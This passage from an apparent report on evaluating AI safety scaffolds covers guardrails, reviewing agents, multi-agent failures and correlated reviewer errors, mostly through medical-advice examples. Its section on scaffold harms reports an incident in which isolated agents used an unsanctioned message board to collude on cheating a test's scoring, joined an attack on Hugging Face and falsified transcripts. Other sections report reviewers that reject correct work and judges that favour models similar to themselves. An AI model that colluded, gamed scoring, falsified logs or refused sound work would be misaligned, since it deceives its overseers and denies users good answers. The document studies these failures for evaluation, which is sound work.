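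The scaffold answers fewer harmful requests and gives half as much dangerous advice, but it refuses ten times as many patients and more often fails to give urgent advice. Suppose 25 of its 35 omissions are refusals. An evaluator who scores only the answers that patients received would leave out those 25 and count 10 omissions against 15, so the scaffold would seem to do better on both kinds of error. All rates should therefore be calculated over every enquiry, including those the system refused.

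Severity weights let an evaluator combine errors that differ in seriousness. If dangerous advice and missing urgent advice count equally, the single model wins with 35 errors to the scaffold's 45. If dangerous advice counts three times as much, the scaffold wins with a weighted score of 65 to the single model's 75. The two systems tie if it counts twice as much. An evaluator who sets the weight after seeing these results can therefore choose which system wins.

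A composite endpoint combines several outcomes into one. The main outcome in the Kenyan trial combined events that experts judged to be treatment failures. Combining events makes sense when each is rare, and only 33 hospital admissions and deaths occurred during the whole study. But a composite can improve when a common, mild problem becomes less frequent, even if a rare, severe one becomes more frequent. The evaluator should report every component and state the range of weights over which the conclusion holds. Patients and clinicians are better placed than the scaffold's developers to set those weights.

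### A margin for usefulness

A safety claim should have to meet two conditions at once. The scaffold must cause less harm than the baseline, and its usefulness must not fall by more than a margin stated in advance. Let h be the share of requests that end in serious harm, u the share of legitimate requests that get a useful answer, and δ the margin. With S for the scaffold and B for the baseline, the conditions are:

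- the upper end of the 95% interval for h(S) − h(B) is below zero
- the lower end of the 95% interval for u(S) − u(B) is above −δ

Drug researchers call a test of the second condition a non-inferiority test. It is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen just because a study is small and imprecise. Suppose the margin is three points, the scaffold's measured usefulness is one point lower, and the systems differ in usefulness on 8% of questions. With 500 questions, the confidence interval runs from 3.5 points worse to 1.5 better, so the scaffold fails. With 1,000, it runs from 2.8 worse to 0.8 better, so the scaffold passes. Because a claim has to pass both tests, neither needs a correction for multiple testing, though passing both takes more questions than passing one.

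The Kenyan trial had no such margin. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their abstract, but in their discussion they caution that finding no difference in severe events is not evidence of equal safety, and that uncertainty remains because they did not prespecify a non-inferiority or safety framework. They cite simulations suggesting that a study of such rare events would need more than 100,000 patients.

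The width of the margin should depend on what the system prevents. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons can justify more refusals than a reviewer that checks advice about painkillers. But even a narrow margin can include serious losses. Three percentage points of 500 enquiries is 15 patients, all of whom might have needed urgent care. Failing to advise urgent care therefore has to count as harm as well as lost usefulness.

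### What output review added to a guardrail

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) is a rare study in which the effect of a review layer can be separated from the rest of the system. The study used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to protect a very small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test had 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 benign ones chosen because they look alarming, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

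In the simplest version, Jev scored each prompt for harmfulness and blocked those above a threshold. In the tiered version, it blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, Qwen wrote a response, which Jev reviewed without seeing the prompt.

| Guardrail | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Benign prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 527 | 3 |
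| Prompt filter, threshold 0.5 | 17 | 27 |
| Prompt filter, threshold 0.765 | 33 | 10 |
| Tiered filter without output review | 47 | 4 |
| Tiered filter with output review | 40 | 10 |
| Tiered filter with output review, retuned | 28 | 10 |

Adding output review to the tiered filter blocked seven more responses to harmful prompts and six to benign ones. A stage that can only block cannot increase the number of harmful prompts answered, so the fall from 47 to 40 is by itself weak evidence that Jev can pick out harmful responses. Jev reviewed 79 responses, 36 of them to harmful prompts, and blocked 13. Blocking 13 at random would have stopped about six responses to harmful prompts and seven to benign ones, close to Jev's actual result. This comparison slightly understates Jev's performance, because some responses to harmful prompts were harmless and letting them through was correct.

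The review also fails the usefulness condition if the margin is three points. Benign refusals rose by only 2.4 points, but with 250 prompts the true rise could be about five.

The review moved the system's operating point, its balance between harmful answers and benign refusals. Changing a threshold does the same thing without an extra stage. With its threshold at 0.765, the prompt filter refused as many benign prompts as the tiered filter with review, but answered 33 harmful ones instead of 40. After Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned all three of the tiered filter's thresholds, it did better than the prompt filter, answering 28 harmful prompts. But they chose those thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring, and a good score is more likely to be due to chance when three thresholds are tuned instead of one. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing up to 10% benign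 refusals, and tested them on the rest, both filters answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of benign ones. The tiered settings chosen in that test sent no responses to review.

To compare two systems at equal refusal rates, an evaluator can run each at several levels of strictness on development prompts and pick settings at which both refuse the same share of benign requests. The evaluator then compares their harmful answers on new prompts and checks that the refusal rates still match. If a reviewer gives no numerical score, the evaluator can vary its strictness by writing several versions of its instructions, from lenient to strict. If one setting refuses too little and the next too much, the evaluator can reach any rate in between by randomly assigning a share of requests to each.

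The trade-off also depends on the mix of requests. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts in this test were harmful. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, then at the study's rates, output review would stop about one more harmful answer per 10,000 requests and refuse about 240 more benign requests. Ordinary questions sound less alarming than the test's benign prompts, so the number of extra refusals would probably be lower, but it would clearly still exceed the number of extra harmful answers stopped.

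A model can also answer a harmful prompt without giving a harmful response. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unprotected model's responses to harmful prompts, six were harmless.

Agents need a similar check on how often they act. Among the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of forbidden calls with ordinary tool prompts, at 11%. But it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Its low rate of forbidden calls came partly from using tools less, so a fair comparison would be between models that use tools equally often on benign requests.

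### Harms that the scaffold introduces

Researchers in drug trials record adverse events whether or not they suspect the drug caused them, then compare the groups. A test of a scaffold should record failures the same way, because agents that exchange messages can fail in ways a single model can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting list of 14 kinds of failure, counted in 1,642 logs from seven popular frameworks. The list covers faults in a system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. For example, an agent may lose earlier context, withhold information that another needs, ignore what another wrote, or approve a wrong result.

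The list is incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and found that 63% matched nothing on the list. Many of those may be ordinary software faults, but an evaluator should still include a category for unexpected failures.

Information lost between agents is fairly easy to count. The evaluator can put a fact that the right answer depends on, such as a warfarin prescription, in material that only the first agent reads, then check whether the final answer takes it into account. Running the single model on the same material shows how often it overlooks the fact without any handover.

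Detecting leaks between agents requires checking the messages they send each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems that were given private data, such as medical records, that the task did not require them to pass on. Multi-agent systems leaked some of it in 68.9% of runs when the researchers counted messages between agents and shared memory as well as final outputs. Counting final outputs alone, the rate was 27.2%, compared with 43.2% for single agents, which would make the multi-agent systems look safer. The paper reports that an audit of final outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between 68.9% and 27.2%, so it is a share of all runs. Such an audit would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak.

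The 68.9% figure covers three channels and the 43.2% figure covers only one, since a single agent has no other agents to send messages to. Whether an internal leak hurts anyone depends on who can read the messages and how long the company keeps them. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat leaks as a proxy for possible harm, so the leak rate is another surrogate measure. A hospital would still want to know if a scheduling agent had passed on a patient's whole record to confirm an appointment.

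Wrong consensus is harder to define, because agreeing quickly is harmless when the answer is right. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Agents agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, and a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both the failures and the successes. The model that labelled the debates did not know the outcome of the successful ones, but the labels for the failures seem to rest on summaries of what went wrong, which may have widened the gaps. Raising the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often.

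Counting such errors is a poor way to measure harm, because 91% of the successful debates also contained at least one. A better measure is the share of questions on which all agents finally agree on a wrong answer, reported alongside the share on which a right answer appeared in the first round and then disappeared. Both can be calculated without judging whether the agents agreed too early.

Delay does harm when a question is urgent. If the woman writes that her stools have turned black, advice to seek emergency care helps her less if it comes after the agents have debated for ten minutes. The average wait can be short even when some urgent answers come late, so the evaluator should count the urgent enquiries that aren't answered within a set time.

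Agents may also communicate when nobody intended them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the test's scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As a group, they reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

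The incident shows that an evaluator can't assume isolation. If supposedly independent samples or reviewers can reach a shared folder or network, their agreement may not be independent, and a score for the final answers would not reflect what the agents did along the way. The incident does not show how often such incidents happen in ordinary scaffolds. The investigators studied agents that had already joined the board, in a test that rewarded hacking, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

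Logs may not reveal it either. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, although only in small tests. An evaluator who counts adverse events from logs should therefore keep those logs on a system the agents can't change, and test before the trial whether one agent can leave a message that another can read.

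## How much harm does a reviewing agent remove?

A reviewing agent's net benefit is the number of errors it repairs or blocks, minus the number it causes. Recall, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that a reviewer flags, is a poor guide to this benefit, although developers often rate reviewers by it. A flagged error can survive revision, and revision can introduce an error into a correct answer that was flagged. In the best-documented small test, the reviewer with the highest recall did not produce the largest gain.

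### Following a draft through review

Suppose a draft tells the woman on warfarin that a few days of ibuprofen are fine. If the reviewer passes it, the error reaches her. If the reviewer flags it, the writer may leave the answer unchanged, correct it by naming a safer painkiller, or suggest aspirin, which also raises her risk of bleeding. Review can also make a correct draft worse, for example if the reviewer objects that a warning against ibuprofen is too cautious and the writer gives in.

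The formula that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives for rounds of debate applies to review as well. Let p be the share of first drafts that are right, a the share of wrong drafts that review repairs, and b the share of right drafts that it damages. Repairs then make up (1 − p)a of all drafts and damage pb, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

As before, the break-even accuracy is a/(a + b), and only a writer below that level gains.

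### One hundred olympiad problems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, recorded what happened to every draft. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tried 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models reviewed its drafts without the answer key: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. When a reviewer rejected a draft, Gemini revised it once. A program checked the answers against the key.

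| Outcome | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong draft, passed | 7 | 21 | 46 |
| Wrong draft, flagged, answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong draft, flagged, new answer also wrong | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong draft, repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right draft, passed | 34 | 51 | 52 |
| Right draft, flagged, answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right draft, damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
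| **Right after review** | **58** | **64** | **52** |

Self-review flagged 85% of the errors and 35% of the right answers. It repaired nine answers and damaged three, a gain of six that could easily be chance (p = 0.146). The reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, flagged 56% of the errors and 2% of the right answers. It repaired twelve answers and damaged none, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0005). But the two final scores do not differ to a statistically significant degree. Llama 3.1 8B changed nothing and doubled the token use.

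For self-review, a is 9/48, or 18.8%, and b is 3/52, or 5.8%, so the break-even accuracy is about 76%. At the same rates, reviewing 100 answers from a writer that is right 90% of the time would repair about 1.9 of the ten wrong answers and damage about 5.2 of the 90 right ones, a net loss of 3.3 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if the rates stay constant and a + b is at most 1, repeated rounds move accuracy steadily towards the break-even point. Further rounds of this self-review would therefore lower the 90% writer's accuracy towards 76%.

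The rates may well differ for a better writer, which might be less likely to give up its right answers or might make mistakes that are harder to find. They are also imprecise. With three damaged answers out of 52, the 95% interval for b runs from about 1% to 16%, so the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94% even if a were known exactly. With gpt-oss-20b, none of the 52 right answers was damaged, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.6%, which would put its break-even accuracy at about 82%.

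A larger study also supports using reviewers from another model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge solutions on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by an unrelated model. One likely reason is that models trained to reason at length already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so a second check by the same model may find few further errors.

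### Criticism that the writer ignores

Self-review did little damage in Tanveer's test because the writer ignored most of its bad advice. The reviewer rejected 18 right answers. The writer kept 15 of them and changed three, all to wrong answers. If the writer had followed the other 15 rejections with the same result, only 43 answers would have been right (the original 52, minus 18, plus the nine repairs). A writer that followed more of the advice might also have repaired some of the nine wrong answers that this one left alone, but even nine more repairs would have brought the total back only to 52.

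Tanveer attributes this to "revision inertia". But the writer was quite selective: it kept 83% of the right answers that self-review rejected and only 22% of the wrong ones. It may have recognised bad criticism, or it may have ignored all criticism and solved each problem again, since a model that has solved a problem once will probably reach the same answer the next time. A placebo review, with a critique of a different problem, could distinguish these explanations. If the writer repaired just as many answers after placebo reviews, the content of the real reviews would add nothing.

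A scaffold does worse when it ignores correct criticism from its reviewer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds running on gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems. One was a pipeline in which a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence, and the other was a group of three peers who discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. In the pipeline, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors, compared with 64% of warnings in the peer group. But useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% among the peers. The pipeline solved 85.2% of the problems, and the peers solved 89.2%.

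The two designs differ in several ways, so ignored criticism may not explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues therefore changed only how the pipeline delivered its reviews. Making the solver acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the solver's working context helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

A changed answer is also often still wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested five models in debates and self-correction and found that 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of those answers had been wrong before the change, so accuracy can still rise. When GPT-4.1 debated problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 84% of its changes led to wrong answers, but its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

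Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged but can change the harm. If a draft omits a warning about bleeding, a revision that also recommends aspirin is more harmful. A safety test therefore needs to rate the severity of the final answer separately, even if the draft was already wrong.

### What the same tokens could have bought

Review by gpt-oss-20b raised token use from 668 to 3,511 per problem. Five first drafts would have used 3,340 tokens, so Tanveer's study should have included a vote over about five drafts as a control. If that vote got 64 or more problems right, the reviewer would provide no gain at equal token use. Under the PACE rule, the reviewer would be credited with a gain only if it beat a vote over six drafts, which would use 4,008 tokens.

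Tanveer also doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b solves alone. If it solves more than 64, it should have been the writer.

The reviewer pipeline in Yang and colleagues' study should be compared with a control that uses as many tokens. The pipeline used about 400,000 tokens per problem, as many as 22 direct answers from the same model, and solved 85.2% of the problems. A single agent that could retry after a failed submission solved 78.8% with about 48,000 tokens per problem. The scaffolds added at most about two points on the easiest problems and roughly 10 to 20 on the harder ones. The additional solutions may be worth the extra tokens, but the study does not show how many of them a vote over 22 direct answers would have found.

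A reviewer can repair more answers than it damages and still do no better than voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that debates among small models corrected more answers than they spoiled in every case, yet a vote over nine independent samples did about as well for the same budget. *When Debate Helps* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring damage against the majority vote instead of a single draft. An answer counts as damaged if the vote was right and the debate's final answer is wrong. Evaluators could count a reviewer's repairs and damage in the same way.

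Checking can beat voting when the compute budget is large. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) sampled several solutions to each problem, used the same model to check each solution up to 32 times, and submitted the one with the best average verdict. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, S solutions with V checks each use as much compute as S(1 + λV) unchecked solutions. In their main experiment λ was 2, so checking four solutions 32 times each used as much compute as generating 260 solutions.

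Singhi and colleagues found that checking looked far better than voting when both methods used the same number of solutions. When they included the compute used for the checks, checking needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same score. With 128 times as much compute, it beat voting's best score by 3.8%. The advantage was largest on hard problems, where the right answer may appear too rarely to win a vote. These results come from a small model on 128 mathematics problems, but they suggest that review helps mainly after voting has stopped improving.

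### Reviewers that reject good work

Like Tanveer's self-reviewer, other AI reviewers sometimes reject right answers. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware code, which describes how a circuit should behave. The test used 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct module and one buggy one, and most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. Reviewers saw the specification and one module at a time, and could not run a simulation.

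The reviewers together rejected 325 correct modules and missed 59 bugs. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false-rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Some reviewers got the rules of the hardware language wrong, and others applied requirements that were not in the specification.

A reviewer can therefore achieve high recall by rejecting nearly everything. Mahmud checked for this by examining the reasons reviewers gave for their 1,309 correct detections, and found that 94% identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A false explanation may not matter if the reviewer only blocks the code, but it will mislead a writer who tries to repair the code.

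On 42 benchmark designs, the reviewing models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 artificial ones, so a test with planted errors can make a reviewer look safer than it is. The benchmark also labeled six other modules "buggy" only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, these modules accounted for half of all bugs counted as missed.

The wording of the request also affects false rejections. Three models improved by 11 to 16 points when Mahmud told them to trace the circuit's behaviour and give their reasons before the verdict. Giving reasons first accounted for about half of the gain, and the tracing instruction did not help when the verdict still came first. Jin and Chen (2026), however, found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking for explanations and fixes made reviewers of ordinary Python code reject more correct programs. Their longest prompt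 asks for a verdict first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict is no. The order of the steps may explain the difference, though nobody has tested both prompts on the same code.

### Why three flags in four can be false

Half of the modules in Mahmud's test were buggy. Errors are often much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of a reviewer's flags are false alarms.

Suppose 2% of a medication assistant's answers are harmful, and a reviewer flags 80% of the harmful answers and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are harmful and the reviewer flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 good ones. Only 160 of its 650 flags are correct, or about one in four. In general, if h is the share of harmful outputs, r the recall and f the false-rejection rate,

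share of flags that are correct = hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

The table applies this formula to some of Mahmud's reviewers.

| Reviewer | Bugs flagged | Correct code flagged | Flags correct if 50% is buggy | If 10% is buggy | If 2% is buggy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 98% | 86% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 88% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 77% | 27% | 6% |
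| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 63% | 16% | 3% |

The real share of errors varies widely between uses. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented references, uses about 2% as a realistic rate for academic papers. At that rate, one in every six to ten references that the best tools flag is invented, compared with fewer than one in 35 for the most aggressive tools. Software patches can be wrong much more often. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) uses a rate of 16.7%, the share of patches for the web framework Django that passed the usual tests but failed a stricter check. At that rate, about three out of four flags from the reviewer in the medication example would be correct.

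Errors in the test's labels can change these figures as much as the reviewer does. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeats part of Jin and Chen's study on benchmarks with checked labels. If 10% of programs were defective, 59.2% of rejections under the longest prompt would be of code those labels mark as correct. The figure fell to 34.7% after the researchers judged whether the reviewers' objections were valid.

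Whether one correct flag in four is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A pharmacist who reads the 650 flagged answers will see 160 of the 200 harmful ones without reading the other 9,350 answers. That may be a good use of her time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for automated review: AI systems already write more code than people can check thoroughly. But if the software deletes flagged answers, 490 patients lose good advice, and that loss counts against the margin for usefulness.

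If a writer revises the flagged answers, even a small rate of damage to good answers matters. Suppose 200 of a writer's 10,000 answers are harmful, and review repairs half of those but makes 1% of the good ones harmful. Review then removes 100 harmful answers and creates 98, a net reduction of two. At these rates, review breaks even when about 98% of the writer's original answers are good, as they are here.

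### When may the reviewer overrule the writer?

One way to limit damage is to restrict what a reviewer may change. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested this by applying two rules to the same reviews. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always became the final decision. Under the evidence gate, it became final only if the reviewer showed that the proposal broke a stated requirement and that the recommended replacement met it. A program checked the evidence against the data.

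In the main experiment, an agent chose one of seven policies. The policy had to protect a particular group and be the best for everyone overall among those that did. The two reviewers were small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with something worse under the broad rule. The gate blocked all of those changes and kept the same number of exact repairs to proposals that broke the requirement.

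The gate was bound to protect correct proposals, because they contain no violation to report. The experiment measures the size of that benefit and of the gate's drawbacks. The drawbacks were small on these tasks but large in a second set, where the agent chose among public projects. When the proposal met every requirement but was not the best available, Mistral found the best one 87.5 percentage points more often under the broad rule than under the gate, and Qwen 51 points more often.

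The better rule therefore depends on how often the writer is right, wrong or merely acceptable. When the models wrote their own proposals for the policy tasks, Qwen got eight of 96 exactly right and Mistral got four. With the broad rule, Qwen's reviewer corrected two proposals and spoiled seven, while Mistral's corrected six and spoiled four. By the earlier formula, the reviewer helps only if the writer's accuracy is below about 2.5% for Qwen and 6% for Mistral. Mistral's reviewer helped because its writer was exactly right only about 4% of the time.

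Ali also gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate it. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced every correct proposal. The same instruction can stop one model from replacing correct proposals and leave another replacing as many as before, so a developer should test it on the model that will use it before relying on it.

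These were two small models on artificial tasks whose requirements a program could check. A medication assistant could use a similar gate for known drug interactions. Its reviewer could overrule advice to take ibuprofen by citing the database entry for the interaction, but it could not remove a correct warning just because it sounded alarming. The reviewer also could not add a missing warning about black stools unless someone had made it a requirement.

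### Passing doubtful answers to a clinician

A reviewer can also withhold a doubtful answer and send it to a person, and this can change which reviewer is preferable. If Tanveer's scaffold had withheld rejected drafts instead of revising them, self-review would have let through 7 wrong answers and withheld 18 right ones, while gpt-oss-20b would have let through 21 wrong answers and withheld 1 right one. The comparison is a little unfair to gpt-oss-20b, because 16% of its reviews stopped at a usage limit and counted as acceptances.

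*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tested such a handoff for medical advice. The reviewer is a program with 15 fixed rules. For example, it flags a reply to a patient that contains a specific dose, and blocks any action that uses the wrong patient's record. It can ask the model for up to two repairs. With the handoff, a message telling the user to consult a healthcare provider replaces any answer the program blocks or escalates. Without the handoff, the researchers scored the original answer.

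The table shows results on 200 synthetic scenarios, using a version of the program that gives the model detailed repair instructions.

| Model | Rule violations without supervision | Violations reaching the user, with handoff | Answers delivered, with handoff | Violations, without handoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
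| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

With the handoff, all five models look almost equally safe, but the program withheld nearly half of Qwen's answers to get this result, and somebody would have to deal with those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired most of its violations when asked and needed very few handoffs.

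The figures without the handoff are less reliable. In a version that only blocked answers, Qwen's violation rate was 82%, compared with 65% without any supervision. Blocking cannot make the original answers worse, so the two figures probably count violations differently.

All these rates measure compliance with the program's own rules, so they are weak evidence of whether the advice was medically sound. An emergency physician who did not know the program's decisions checked a sample from a larger test with Llama 3.1 70B, in which no violations reached the user. Of 30 answers that the program had allowed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them at the highest severity. All five contained clinical reasoning errors that the rules do not cover, such as a misread laboratory result. None of the 20 handoff messages was harmful in itself, but all lacked critical information.

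One physician rated 30 allowed answers, which gives a 95% interval of 7% to 34% for the harmful share. The physician did not rate the model's unsupervised answers, so the study cannot show how much clinical harm the program removed. It does show that advice can be dangerous even when the violation rate is zero.

### What to report about a review layer

A claim that a reviewer makes outputs safer should come with these measurements:

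- **Counts for every path.** Developers should report how many right and wrong drafts the reviewer passed and flagged, and how many flagged drafts the writer repaired, damaged, left unchanged or replaced with another wrong answer. Readers can then calculate the expected benefit for a writer with a different error rate.
- **Severity before and after review.** Blinded experts should rate drafts and final answers, including a random sample of those that the reviewer passed.
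- **The error rate in real use.** It should come from ordinary requests, because a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad outputs will overstate the share of useful flags.
- **The fate of flagged outputs.** This includes the share withheld, who handles them, how long the user waits and how much staff time they take.
- **Results at equal compute.** The reviewed system needs to face a vote over first drafts, or self-review where answers cannot be counted, and also the reviewer's model answering alone.
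- **The effect of the criticism itself.** A placebo review shows how much of the gain comes from a second attempt.
- **Stability of the verdicts.** In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a second review of the same program reversed 28 of 167 mistaken rejections. A developer who resubmits rejected work until it passes will therefore see different error rates from those of a single review.

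## Do more reviewers catch what the first one missed?

More reviewers usually catch some of the errors the first one missed, but often far fewer than you would expect from their individual recall, because language models tend to overlook the same errors. Each added reviewer also rejects some good outputs that the others would have passed. The balance between extra errors caught and good outputs rejected differs so much from one pair of reviewers to another that a developer has to measure it.

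### Two reviewers that each miss 20%

The argument for adding reviewers relies on multiplying their miss rates. If one reviewer misses 20% of harmful answers and a second also misses 20%, the pair should miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and a third with the same miss rate would bring the figure down to 0.8%. This assumes that the second reviewer does as well on the answers the first missed as on any others. But an answer that approves taking ibuprofen with warfarin in a careful, well-informed tone may fool both.

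Let q be the share of harmful answers that each reviewer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same answers. Then

share missed by both = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q at 20% and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times the figure for independent reviewers. The second reviewer then catches 40% of what the first one missed instead of 80%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general form for miss rates p₁ and p₂:

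share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If either reviewer can block an answer, adding a second one also increases false rejections. When each wrongly flags 5% of the good answers, two independent reviewers together flag 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of them. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, they flag 7.4%. The table adds a second reviewer to the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 2% of them harmful.

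| Reviewers | Harmful answers missed, of 200 | Good answers flagged, of 9,800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 40 | 490 |
| Two, independent | 8 | 956 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 24 | 723 |

As before, about one in four of the first reviewer's flags is correct. Of the answers that only the second reviewer flags, about one in sixteen is harmful, whether the reviewers are independent or correlated, because the first reviewer has already removed most of the harmful answers. A developer could instead block an answer only when both reviewers flag it. With a correlation of 0.5, this cuts false rejections to 2.6% but raises misses to 28%.

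With three reviewers, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often all of them miss the same error. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, so that any two miss 12% together. All three might then miss anything from 4% to 12%, which means the third reviewer might catch as much as two-thirds of what the other two both missed, or none of it. Chen proves more generally that pairwise correlations can't show how often a group of three or more fails together.

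### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a reviewer tempted by the same wrong option as the writer is still less likely to catch the mistake.

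Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

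Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how such similarity affects a judge. They measured similarity as the agreement between two models' answers beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

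In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. A pair of better reviewers can still miss less overall. If each misses only 5% and the correlation is 0.7, both miss 3.6%, far less than the 12% in the earlier example. But the second reviewer catches only 29% of what the first missed, so it adds less for its price.

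More recent measurements point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

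k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time. Some of these "errors" are probably defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

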